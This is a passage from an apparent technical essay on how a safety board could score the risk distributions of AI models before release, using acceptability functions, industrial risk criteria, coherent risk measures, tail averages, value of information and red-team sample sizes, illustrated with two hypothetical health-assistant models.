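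A better reason for concavity is that many harms at once can overwhelm institutions. If a hospital can treat 20 poisoning cases a day, the 21st patient is likely to do worse than the first. But this applies only to harms that occur in one place on one day. At a rate of 1, the million users in the example suffer about 14 serious harms a day across the whole country, and doubling that number would be unlikely to overwhelm any hospital. A faulty update that injured 100 people in one city in an afternoon could overwhelm the hospitals there. The board should therefore apply the curvature to the size of a cluster and keep the function linear in the long-run rate.

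When failures are correlated, many are more likely to happen at once. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, simulated AI agents that handle customers' money. With invented parameters, one agent working alone needed a buffer of $2,245 against its worst 1% of losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needed only $153, because good luck for some offset bad luck for others. When all 256 used the same underlying model, each needed $782.

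Correlation of this kind widens the range of total harm without changing the average, so it isn't a reason for curvature if the harms add up. If the board has another reason for curvature, the correlation makes that curvature matter more. Correlation between the causes of a single harm, however, raises the average. In the same simulation, one attack could make an agent more likely to act harmfully, harder to stop and able to reach more accounts. Allowing for this raised the average loss from $838 to $1,775. That correction belongs in the risk distribution, and adding curvature to a(r) as well would count it twice.

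Many people are also especially averse to disasters. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million but considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people seem highly averse. Public feeling can outweigh risk estimates altogether. Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical risk of death was low.

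The objection to disaster aversion is that it values a life lost among many above a life lost alone. Suppose a regulator weighs each accident by the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people then counts as 10,000, or 100 times as much per person as a single death. The regulator would prefer 50 deaths in separate accidents, which count as 50, to a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100 people, which counts as 100, even though the second option would kill only one person on average.

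Disasters also destroy communities and discredit whole industries. Defenders of curvature in the number of deaths can cite these real harms, but the board can list them separately and estimate their size. Curvature is a crude substitute for those estimates, and it hides how much weight the board has given to the harms.

### Engineering bands and frequency-number curves

In the middle band of the British industrial criteria, where a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a company must take any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under HSE's guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, the cost was grossly disproportionate if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeded a threshold, which was at least 1 and rose as the risk approached the intolerable band. HSE mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but acknowledged that it was unclear how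 the threshold should rise.

Suppose having pharmacists check the health assistant's dosing answers would cost £5 million a year and prevent one death. Using HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million for the value of preventing a death, the cost is about three times the benefit. A company near the top of the middle band would have to pay for the checks, while one near the bottom could refuse.

A ramp resembles ALARP, but it gives a rate of 1 the same middling score whether or not the company has ignored a cheap fix. Under ALARP, that rate is tolerable only if the company has done everything practicable to reduce it. Acceptability in the middle band therefore depends on both r and the cost of reducing r. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report criticism that ALARP is vague, is harmfully risk-averse and slows innovation. ALARP is vague, but it has an advantage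 over a fixed limit, which gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the limit.

A frequency-number (F-N) curve plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N on logarithmic axes. A regulator draws a straight line across the graph and rejects any site whose curve rises above it. The slope of the line reflects how averse the regulator is to disasters. The two lines below both allow accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years.

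| Deaths (N or more) | Tolerable frequency, slope −1 | Tolerable frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |

A site exactly on the first line would lose an average of 0.023 lives a year in accidents with 10 to 99 deaths, and another 0.023 in accidents with 100 to 999. With a slope of −1, lives therefore count equally whatever the size of the accident. On the second line the averages are about 0.018 and 0.0018, so the regulator tolerates only a tenth as many deaths in the larger accidents. This is roughly the same as weighting accidents by the square of the number of deaths. HSE assumes a slope of −1 in its chemical guidance. It tells inspectors to rely on the expected loss of life, citing research that questions explicit aversion to scale.

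Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can produce unreasonable conclusions. For example, suppose a plant's accidents can kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its FN-curve is at 90% of the slope −1 line at each of those points. The plant passes, with an average of 0.025 deaths a year. A second plant, whose only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 1.1 times in 10,000 years, fails even though it averages only 0.011 deaths a year. Evans and Verlander prefer to assign a disutility to each size of accident and minimise the average disutility, which is equivalent to averaging an acceptability function.

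Some regulators set a de minimis level, below which they ignore a risk. An acceptability function represents this as a flat stretch at 1 for risks near zero. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* suggests treating such risks as too low a priority to regulate rather than as acceptable, which avoids having to ask to whom they are acceptable. It also warns that the combined effect of many small risks has received too little attention. For example, a de minimis level of 1 serious harm per million conversations would allow 50 serious harms a year from an assistant that has 50 million conversations a year, and 500 from ten such assistants.

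### Numerical targets and what carries over to AI

Koessler and colleagues collect targets from other industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For hazardous industries generally, the consultancy Risktec gives the same two figures for the public, but per person per year, and an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE first chose the worker limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced.

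The board's limit of 1 in 10,000 is per conversation, while the upper limit for the public, also 1 in 10,000, is a yearly risk of death. For the average user, the board's limit means a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm each year. If 1 in 50 of those harms were fatal, the yearly risk of death would be 1 in 10,000, the most British regulators would tolerate from a nuclear plant. The comparison isn't quite fair, since users choose to use the assistant and get the benefit themselves, but it suggests that the proposed limit is not cautious.

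The structure of these criteria carries over to AI better than the numbers do. A board can state its unit, set two limits instead of one, and require a cost test between them. It can also draw an F-N curve for faults that would hurt many users at once. But it can't simply adopt a target of one failure in a billion hours, because by the rule of three it would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a system met it. Aircraft engineers can estimate such low rates by combining the known failure rates of parts, but neural networks don't have parts with known failure rates.

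A target per plant-year also assumes that the plant stays the same size, but an AI company can grow from a thousand users to a hundred million without changing the model. Koessler and colleagues add that AI is general-purpose and that estimates of its risks are still highly unreliable. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

### Acceptance sets and the coherence axioms

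A minimum average score turns an acceptability function into an acceptance set, and researchers in mathematical finance have studied which acceptance sets are reasonable. Artzner and colleagues proposed four properties and called a measure of risk "coherent" if it had all four. In the table, X and Y are uncertain amounts of total harm, ρ is the measure of risk, m is a fixed amount of harm and λ is a positive number.

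| Axiom | Formula | What it would claim about AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every case, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A system that never does more harm than another is not riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m | Ten certain extra injuries raise the risk by ten injuries |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) | Twice the harm in every case is twice the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two systems together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

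Monotonicity is hard to dispute. In finance, translation invariance also means that a bank can offset a possible loss of £1 million by setting £1 million aside. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this fails for AI agents, because no reserve can undo a leak of private data. Containment, such as human review or limits on what an agent can access, reduces such harm, but its effect isn't constant. In their simulation, each extra unit of review cut a high-end estimate of losses by $4,056 at first, but by only $589 once there was already a lot of review.

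Positive homogeneity fails if harms overwhelm hospitals or reviewers, since twice the harm is then more than twice as bad. Many theorists drop it and keep a weaker condition, convexity, under which a blend of two risks is never riskier than the same blend of their separate risk figures. (A convex measure of risk dislikes uncertainty, as a concave acceptability function does. The words are opposite because one measures badness and the other acceptability.)

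Subadditivity rules out some popular criteria. Suppose a regulator accepts any system with no more than a 5% yearly chance of causing a death. Two independent systems with a 4% chance each would pass, but a single product combining them would have a 7.8% chance and fail. A company could therefore get a failing product approved by splitting it in two. *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) describes the financial version of this rule, value at risk, which limits the probability of a loss and in general is not convex. Value at risk also ignores the size of the loss. Coherent measures avoid the splitting problem. They also give no credit for diversification when two systems always fail together, as two products built on the same model might.

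*Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) connects these axioms to the geometry of the acceptance set. A convex measure corresponds to a convex set, so if models A and B are both acceptable, so is sending half of all conversations to each. Positive homogeneity corresponds to a cone, so any acceptable position remains acceptable at every larger scale. A board that approved an AI pilot with 1,000 users would also have to approve a release to 100 million. Few boards would accept that commitment, which seems the best reason not to adopt the full set of axioms for AI harms.

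### Including benefits and several kinds of harm

The simplest way to include benefits is to subtract the harm from them. If the health assistant prevents 2 serious harms per 10,000 conversations and causes r, its net benefit is 2 − r. Dividing by 2 gives 1 − r/2, the linear function in the table. This justifies the endpoint, since at r = 2 the assistant does as much harm as good. Above 2 it does more harm than good, so the score should be negative.

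Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, work through a case of this kind, an image classifier that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. They define risk as expected cost, with benefits counted as negative costs. A manual inspection costs £350. On their assumed figures, an unrepaired crack costs nearly £50,000 on average. In testing, the classifier passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, so missed cracks alone would cost about £1,500 per cracked weld checked.

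Whether to use the classifier depends on how common cracks are. If cracks were the only defects and more than 87.2% of welds had none, the best policy was to use the classifier and send its most serious findings to an inspector. The method needs no separate limit on acceptable risk, because the costs determine when the classifier is worth using. However, all the value judgements are then contained in the assumed costs, including the cost assigned to a rupture that might kill someone.

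A weighted sum extends this to several harms. If r₁ is the rate of deaths, r₂ the rate of hospital admissions and r₃ the rate of privacy breaches, the board can score

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

where each weight w states how bad that harm is. A weight of 50 for deaths and 1 for admissions means that the board would accept one more death to prevent 51 admissions. HSE uses a similar method when it values injuries by how society rates them relative to death. Nagaraj and Lee object that a fixed exchange rate hides a value judgement inside a constant. But a board that publishes its weights has hidden very little, and people who disagree can change them and recalculate. The method is weaker for harms that nobody knows how to place on a common scale.

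The board can also set a separate limit for each harm, such as one for deaths and another for privacy breaches. A system that exceeds either limit fails, however well it does on the other. HSE describes an equity-based criterion like this, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection and a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Separate limits make most sense when the people at risk are not the people who benefit. The drawback is that a system that saves hundreds of lives can fail because it slightly exceeds the limit for a minor harm. A sensible compromise is to keep hard limits for a few harms that the board would never trade off against others, and use weights for the rest.

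Nagaraj and Lee set a separate limit on the tail average of each type of harm, which is the mean outcome in the worst 1% of cases, and a strict limit on the probability of irreversible catastrophes. Their calculation produces the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the system acceptable, rather than the usual risk score. In their first simulation, about half of the combinations passed. Below a certain amount of human review, the system was unacceptable however much effort went into making actions reversible, which a single score would not have shown.

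One preprint, which has no real deployment data, concludes that irreversible harm can be acceptable only with prevention, meaning that the agent cannot take the catastrophic action at all. Part of the argument is arithmetic: a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 sessions permits 1,000 catastrophes in a million sessions. The formal proof, however, assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action, although review stopped many of them in the first simulation. The assumption is also false where a person has to approve every large payment before it leaves the bank. The preprint's most useful idea for a board is probably its list of acceptable safeguard combinations, which doesn't depend on the proof.

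## Scoring the distribution, compared with a point-estimate threshold

The safety board has a risk distribution for each model and a choice of acceptability functions. It needs a decision rule to choose whether to release model A, model B or neither. The available rules lead to different decisions, even though they all start from the same test results.

### From a best estimate to an average score

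Both models pass a point-estimate threshold, and B looks better because its observed rate is lower. The amount of testing makes no difference under this rule, so a model that had caused no harm in 1,000 test conversations would also pass, with an observed rate of 0.

Comparing the mean of the risk distribution with the limit partly corrects this. With a flat prior, the model with 1,000 harmless conversations has a mean rate of 10 per 10,000 and fails. A and B both have a mean of 0.8, so both pass and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

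A stricter rule compares an upper bound with the limit. The true rate has a 95% probability of being below the 95% upper bound, which is 1.16 for A and 1.55 for B, so both models fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* lets developers use either the mean or an upper bound, but here both models pass on the mean and fail on the upper bound. A developer who could pick the check after seeing the results could pass either model, so developers have to choose the check beforehand.

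Under the same recommendations, an interval that overlaps the limit is a reason to collect a larger sample. If A's observed rate stayed at 0.75, its upper bound would drop below 1 after about 480,000 conversations in total. If B's stayed at 0.60, about 200,000 would be enough.

The exceedance probability, which is the probability that the true rate is above the limit, is 15.7% for A and 26.5% for B. Requiring it to be below 5% is equivalent to requiring a 95% upper bound below the limit. The probability is more informative to report because it shows how far a model is from passing. Neither rule accounts for how far above the limit the rate might be.

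The tail average does. It is the mean rate in the worst stated fraction of the risk distribution:

CVaR = E[r | r ≥ q]

For the worst 5% of the distribution, q is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate is above q, A would cause an average of 1.27 serious harms per 10,000 conversations and B would cause 1.83.

Expected acceptability uses the whole distribution. The board multiplies the score of each possible rate by its probability and adds up the results:

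E[a(r)] = ∫ a(r) f(r) dr

Here f(r) is the probability density of the harm rate. For the linear function this equals 1 − mean/2, which is 0.60 for both models. For the concave function it equals 1 − (mean² + variance)/4, which is 1 − 0.68/4 = 0.83 for A and 1 − 0.80/4 = 0.80 for B. (Both formulas ignore the flat stretch above r = 2, which is too unlikely to change the rounded scores.)

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
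|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.75 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |
| 95% upper bound | 1.16 | 1.55 | A |
| Probability of a rate above 1 | 15.7% | 26.5% | A |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 1.27 | 1.83 | A |
| Expected acceptability, step at 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | A |
| Expected acceptability, ramp | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| Expected acceptability, linear | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Expected acceptability, concave | 0.83 | 0.80 | A |
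| Expected acceptability, convex | 0.458 | 0.482 | B |

A gap of 0.03 on the concave function is hard to interpret until the board converts it back into harm. A scores the same as a model with a known rate of 0.82, and B scores the same as a model with a known rate of 0.89. For the service with a million users, the difference between those rates is about 350 serious harms a year.

To decide whether to release either model, the board needs a minimum score as well as a ranking. A natural choice is the score of a model known to be exactly at the limit, which is 0.5 for the linear function, 0.75 for the concave one and 0.37 for the convex one. Both models pass under all three functions. The step function needs a different kind of minimum, because its expected score is the probability of meeting the limit. A minimum of 0.95 would reproduce the upper-bound rule, and both models would fail.

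### A stricter limit can favour the less-tested model

Suppose the board becomes more cautious and lowers the limit to 0.7. The probability of meeting it is 33% for A and 46% for B, so a step function now favours B, even though the risk estimates for both models are unchanged. Both means are above the new limit, and B is more likely to fall below it because its distribution is wider.

The ranking reverses at a limit between 0.8 and 0.85. Below that point, a company would do better under this rule by testing less, which is the opposite of what a stricter limit should encourage. The board can avoid this by requiring a high probability of meeting the limit, such as 95%, and not using the rule to rank models that fail. It could also use a concave function, which never scores a model higher for having a wider distribution around the same mean.

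### Tail measures for a model's answers

Evaluators can also apply these measures to a single model's answers. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) criticises evaluations that test a model at a few settings, average the harm scores and compare the average with a limit. Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can make the worst answers much worse while barely changing the average.

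Long's framework estimates how harmful the answers are across many prompts and settings. For each combination, it calculates the mean harm, the tail average and the probability that an answer exceeds a stated toxicity level. It also measures the share of settings that are nearly as safe as the safest one, and how much the risk at each setting differs between stakeholders, such as content moderators, developers and demographic groups of users.

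Long simulates these stakeholders. Each one draws prompts on the topics that concern it, uses its typical settings, and rates the answers with its own strictness and bias. The starting values come from public datasets of toxic text and human ratings. Long then uses the simulated ratings to correct an automated judge's scores.

Long presents the simulation as a way to find contentious settings before consulting real communities, not as a substitute for consulting them. This is sensible, because people's ratings of offensive comments are weak evidence of how patients would weigh a dosing error. The framework's printed formula for the tail average also needs correcting before anyone implements it. It divides by the size of the tail once too often, so the result for the worst 5% is 20 times too high.

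A tail average over answers measures chance variation, which more testing won't reduce. The figures of 1.27 for A and 1.83 for B measure uncertainty about the rate, and more testing would tend to bring them closer to the mean. A report that gives a tail average should therefore state whether it measures chance variation or uncertainty about the rate.

### Choosing a model without agreeing on a function

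Board members who can't agree on an acceptability function may still agree on a model. One model has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, at every level of harm, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Anyone who prefers less harm should then choose it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is less likely than B to have a rate above 1 but more likely to have a rate above 0.7.

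Second-order dominance is easier to achieve. For harm rates, one option dominates another if its average over the worst part of the distribution is no higher for any fraction, from the worst 1% up to the whole distribution. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theorem that every risk-averse decision-maker will prefer the dominant option. With the flat prior, A dominates B because the means are equal and A's tail averages are lower. If the board's members agree only that the acceptability function should be concave and fall as the harm rate rises, A is therefore at least as good for all of them, even if they disagree on the exact curve.

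This result depends on the tie between the means. The alternative prior that favours low rates gives B the lower mean, and A no longer dominates. The linear function then scores B higher, at 0.65 to A's 0.61, and the concave function scores both at about 0.84. A is still less likely to exceed 1 (13% against 19%). If a reasonable change of prior reverses the ranking, the board should admit that the evidence isn't strong enough to separate the models.

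Nitsure and colleagues used dominance to compare 12 language models. They took an existing dataset of the models' answers to 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic measures into one quality score per answer. Samples of this size rarely show dominance at every level, so they ranked the models by how far each one fell short of it. Public leaderboards often rank models by how frequently each one beats the others. Flan-T5 came sixth on that measure but close to last in the rankings based on dominance. The rankings differ because counting wins ignores how bad the losing answers are. The models are now several generations old, but counting wins has the same weakness for newer ones.

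In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used dominance in training. The existing Safe RLHF method uses human feedback to make a model more helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. They replaced the limit on the average with a comparison between the model's whole distribution of harm scores and that of the model before this training, and tried several ways of weighting the distribution.

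On a small model with 3 billion parameters, the existing method gave safe answers 93% of the time. A version that weighted only the worst tail gave them 97% of the time. A version with equal weights gave them 92% of the time, and one that targeted a single percentile 88%, with large differences between training runs. The scoring model used in training also judged these answers, which could have inflated all of these rates. With an independent judge and a separate set of harmful requests, the tail-weighted version won 29% of comparisons with the existing method, lost 25% and tied the rest.

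The tail-weighted version also had a higher average harm score than the existing method, and its answers were rated less helpful. A board that selects models only by their tail average could make the same trade-off without noticing, so it should also check the mean.

### The worst case over plausible models

The worst-case rule judges a system by its highest harm rate under any plausible interpretation of the evidence. If harder questions from real users could triple the harm rate, A and B both have a worst-case mean rate of 2.4 and fail. It is hard to decide which interpretations are plausible, because someone can nearly always imagine one that gives a higher rate.

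*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail draws on several theories of the world, only one of which is right. If it averaged their predictions, the wrong theories could outweigh the right one. If it used the most pessimistic prediction, it would never underestimate the harm, but one far-fetched theory could block every action. As a compromise, it multiplies each theory's predicted harm by the theory's probability given the evidence, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction of harm.

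The table applies this to a release decision, with invented numbers and the harm rate again per 10,000 conversations.

| Account of the evidence | Probability | Harm rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test was representative | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Real users ask harder questions | 18% | 3 | 0.54 |
| The follow-up missed most harms | 2% | 20 | 0.40 |

The average rate is 1.34 and the plain worst case is 20. The second account has the highest product, so the compromise gives a rate of 3.

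Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the probability of harm this method selects will be at least as high as the true one once there is enough data. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with a probability above zero. It doesn't establish how much data is enough, which a board would need to know before relying on the bound. In the example, if the follow-up missed most harms, the true rate is 20 and the bound of 3 is far too low.

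The method can even be less cautious than the mean. If the three probabilities were 90%, 9% and 1%, the first account would have the highest product, and the method would give a rate of 0.5, below the average of 0.92. Bengio and colleagues regard the practical guardrail as an open problem. For now, a board would do better to report both the average and the plain worst case, with the assumptions behind each.

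### When uncertainty about the rate matters

If the board uses a linear function and makes one final choice, uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect the decision. A and B have the same mean, so the board has no reason to prefer either one.

Curvature changes this, as the concave and convex scores in the table show. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, also changes it. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. An ambiguity-averse board might choose A even with a linear function, because it has more confidence in a distribution based on 200,000 conversations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* similarly suggests that regulators could keep AI models out of some uses, such as healthcare and lending, when the risk estimates are very uncertain, even if the risk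 has not reached a critical level.

However, ambiguity aversion can increase expected harm. If A's mean rate were 0.9 and B's were 0.8, a board that chose A for its better evidence would expect about 500 more serious harms a year. If the board doesn't believe the 0.8, it should first correct the distribution, for instance by raising B's rate to allow for harder questions. Ambiguity aversion is more defensible if the board can't put a probability on the error, or if it has reason to think that companies' mistakes tend to make their products look safe.

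### What more testing is worth

Uncertainty also matters, whatever the shape of the function, if the board can reduce it before choosing. The value of information is the improvement that the board can expect from deciding after a test instead of before it:

VoI = lowest expected cost now − average of the lowest expected cost after each possible result

A test has value only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the board used the linear function and could learn B's true rate exactly. It would release B if that rate was below 0.8 per 10,000 and A otherwise. Given B's risk distribution, this would lower the expected rate of serious harm from 0.8 to 0.64 per 10,000. At 50 million conversations a year, that is about 780 fewer serious harms annually. Learning A's true rate instead would prevent only about 400, because A's rate is less uncertain.

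No test reveals the exact rate, but testing B on another 150,000 conversations, to match A's total, would provide most of the benefit of knowing it. The extra testing would prevent about 680 serious harms a year on average and cause about 12, if the test users acted on the answers they got. B's wide distribution counts against releasing it under a concave function, but also makes further testing worthwhile. The board could release A in the meantime, so testing need not delay the service.

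Di Francesco and colleagues calculated the value of information for their classifier of weld X-rays. They compared three strategies: an inspector checks every image, the classifier works alone, or the classifier sends its most serious findings to an inspector. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures. Porosity means gas bubbles in the metal, and lack of penetration means the weld doesn't reach the full depth of the joint.

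| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier alone | Classifier and inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

To find the value of perfect information, they drew many possible error rates for the classifier from its risk distribution and found the cheapest strategy for each. They then compared the average cost of these strategies with the cost of the single strategy that looks cheapest now.

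For 100 images of welds that lacked penetration, better knowledge of the classifier was worth up to £5,107. The classifier recognised all 60 such welds in the test, but under the paper's prior it would still be expected to pass about 1 in 64 as sound. Passing one would cost an average of £97,500 by the paper's estimate, while using the classifier alone saves £350 per image on inspection. Using it alone would therefore be cheaper if it missed fewer than about 1 in 280. After the test, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of that, so more testing could plausibly change the decision.

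More testing was worth nothing for welds with no defect. The classifier's error rate was also uncertain for these welds, but no likely test result would have made another strategy cheaper. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that testing should go where it could change a decision, which is not always where the uncertainty is greatest. They would stop once further testing costs more than it is worth, and they consider the model's risk at that point to be as low as reasonably practicable.

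The £5,107 is an upper limit, since real tests leave some uncertainty. It also depends on the inspector never making mistakes, which Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Anyone copying the method faces a larger problem, because nobody knows in advance which welds lack penetration. A real project would therefore have to choose one strategy for its whole mix of welds and calculate the value of testing for that mix.

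### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

The 95% in an upper-bound rule is a convention, but the board can derive its own figure from the costs of its possible mistakes. It can release an unsafe model, or it can hold back a safe one. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second, and let p be the probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

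p × L ≤ 1 − p, or p ≤ 1/(1 + L)

If releasing an unsafe model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the board should release a model that has up to a 50% chance of being unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model is four times as bad, the maximum is 20%. The 95% rule sets the maximum at 5%, which corresponds to treating the release of an unsafe model as 19 times as bad.

If "unsafe" means a rate above 1 per 10,000, A's exceedance probability of 15.7% justifies release only if L is at most about 5.4, and B's 26.5% only if L is at most about 2.8. A board that thinks a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong delay should release neither model yet. This calculation treats all unsafe rates as equally bad, whether 1.01 or 50 per 10,000. A board that wants to distinguish between unsafe rates should use expected acceptability with a graded function.

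Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the loss ratio to work out how many tests a model must pass without a failure. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which does so at a rate p₁, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate p₀. If n independent tests find no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

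[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a wrong delay and starts with even odds. The tests must then reduce the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 tests if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%, which is the board's limit of 1 in 10,000. Kaur assumes an evaluator could run at most 100,000 tests, so the last figure is barely feasible.

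Kaur's calculation gives 915 tests because it assumes that the acceptable model fails 0.5% of the time, half as often as the unsafe one. The acceptable model is then also unlikely to pass every test, so a perfect result is weaker evidence than it would be if the acceptable model never failed. In that case, 459 tests would be enough, because a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing that many in a row. If the acceptable rate were 0.9%, the regulator would need about 4,560 tests.

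A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 tests without a failure only about 1% of the time, so a rule that requires zero failures would nearly always hold back the models it is supposed to approve. A practical rule has to allow for some failures, each of which roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. With 3,000 tests and 15 failures, the average number for an acceptable model, the odds still fall by a factor of just over 100. A regulator who wants typical acceptable models to pass should therefore plan for about 3,000 tests at these rates, not 915.

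More tests are needed when the tests resemble each other. If evaluators write ten variants of each prompt and the results are slightly correlated (0.1), Kaur's correction means that 1,900 prompts provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Better attacks reduce the number of tests needed. If a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, each failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, so three independent campaigns are enough. Kaur points out that a high success rate is useless if the red team does just as well against acceptable models. Evaluators can check this only by trying the same attack on models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable, and few laboratories report doing so.

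### The case for a simple limit

Scoring a distribution requires a prior, a function and an estimate of the harm each failure causes. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for the most capable AI models too unreliable to depend on this heavily. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger extra safety measures. Testing whether a model can carry out a given cyberattack is much easier than estimating how much damage criminals would do with it.

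Koessler and colleagues would have companies define a risk threshold first. Analysts would trace how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. They would then set a capability threshold and safety measures to keep the risk below the risk threshold. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues add that applying a risk threshold directly to each release may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

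The example of A and B supports this concern. Changing either the prior or the shape of the function changed the preferred model, and a company could make either change without attracting much attention because both are technical. A limit based on a simple count gives a company fewer ways to get the answer it wants.

One reply is that a capability threshold hides the same value judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* agrees that such thresholds contain a risk tolerance, in a less explicit form. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% yearly chance that a new model enables a billion-dollar cyberattack. Analysts expect 50 criminal groups to try, so the model can be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.02 percentage points. They choose hacking tasks that a model with that much effect could only just complete, and the rule becomes "no release without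 extra safeguards if the model completes these tasks". Neither the 1% nor the 50 groups appears in the rule. If 500 groups tried, the same rule would allow a chance of nearly 10%.

The reply is correct about any capability threshold that a company sets without stating a risk threshold. It is weaker against the proposal of Koessler and colleagues, which requires the company to state the risk threshold first. The proposal still relies on an uncertain estimate, but analysts make it before any particular release depends on it, and outsiders can challenge it if the company publishes the reasoning. The proposal's weakness is that the capability threshold has to be recalculated when the number of attackers or the quality of the safeguards changes.

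A board can also combine the two approaches by using expected acceptability to set the simple limit. Suppose the safety board wants to limit how often the health assistant gives dangerous answers. If 5% of those answers cause serious harm, a harm rate of 1 per 10,000 conversations corresponds to 20 dangerous answers per 10,000. If the true share is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the linear function still gives a limit of 20, but the concave function lowers it to about 17. The board makes that calculation once, and whoever tests the next model only has to count dangerous answers.

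## Eliciting acceptability from people

The choice between models A and B depended on the limit and on the shape of the acceptability function. Both are value judgements that more testing can't settle, so the safety board has to get them from people, such as its own members, patients or the wider public. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such judgements into numbers or rankings. Few people have considered how much worse 2 serious harms per 10,000 conversations would be than 1. Many will work out an answer on the spot, so the wording of the question can influence what they say.

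| Procedure | Sample question for the health assistant |
|---|---|
| Inference from existing risks | How often do telephone advice lines, which patients already use, cause serious harm? |
| Direct judgement | The assistant causes 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations. Is that acceptable? If not, how many times safer would it have to be? |
| Gamble | Which known rate is as acceptable as an even chance of 0 or 2? |
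| Willingness to pay | How much more would you pay each year for an assistant that halved your risk of serious harm? |
| Choice experiment | Would you choose an assistant with a rate of 0.5 for £12 a month, or one with a rate of 1 for £4? |
| Swing weighting | If you could reduce only one of these harms from its worst plausible level to zero, which would you choose? |
| Citizens' deliberation | You have heard from doctors, patients and the company. What limit would you set, and why? |

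### Inferring acceptance from existing risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, looked for acceptable levels of risk in accident records instead of asking people. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, his central assumption was that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, the risks people already run for a given benefit show what they find acceptable.

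Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and the death rates of several other activities with estimates of their benefits. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote three of his conclusions. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. The public would accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the death rate from disease.

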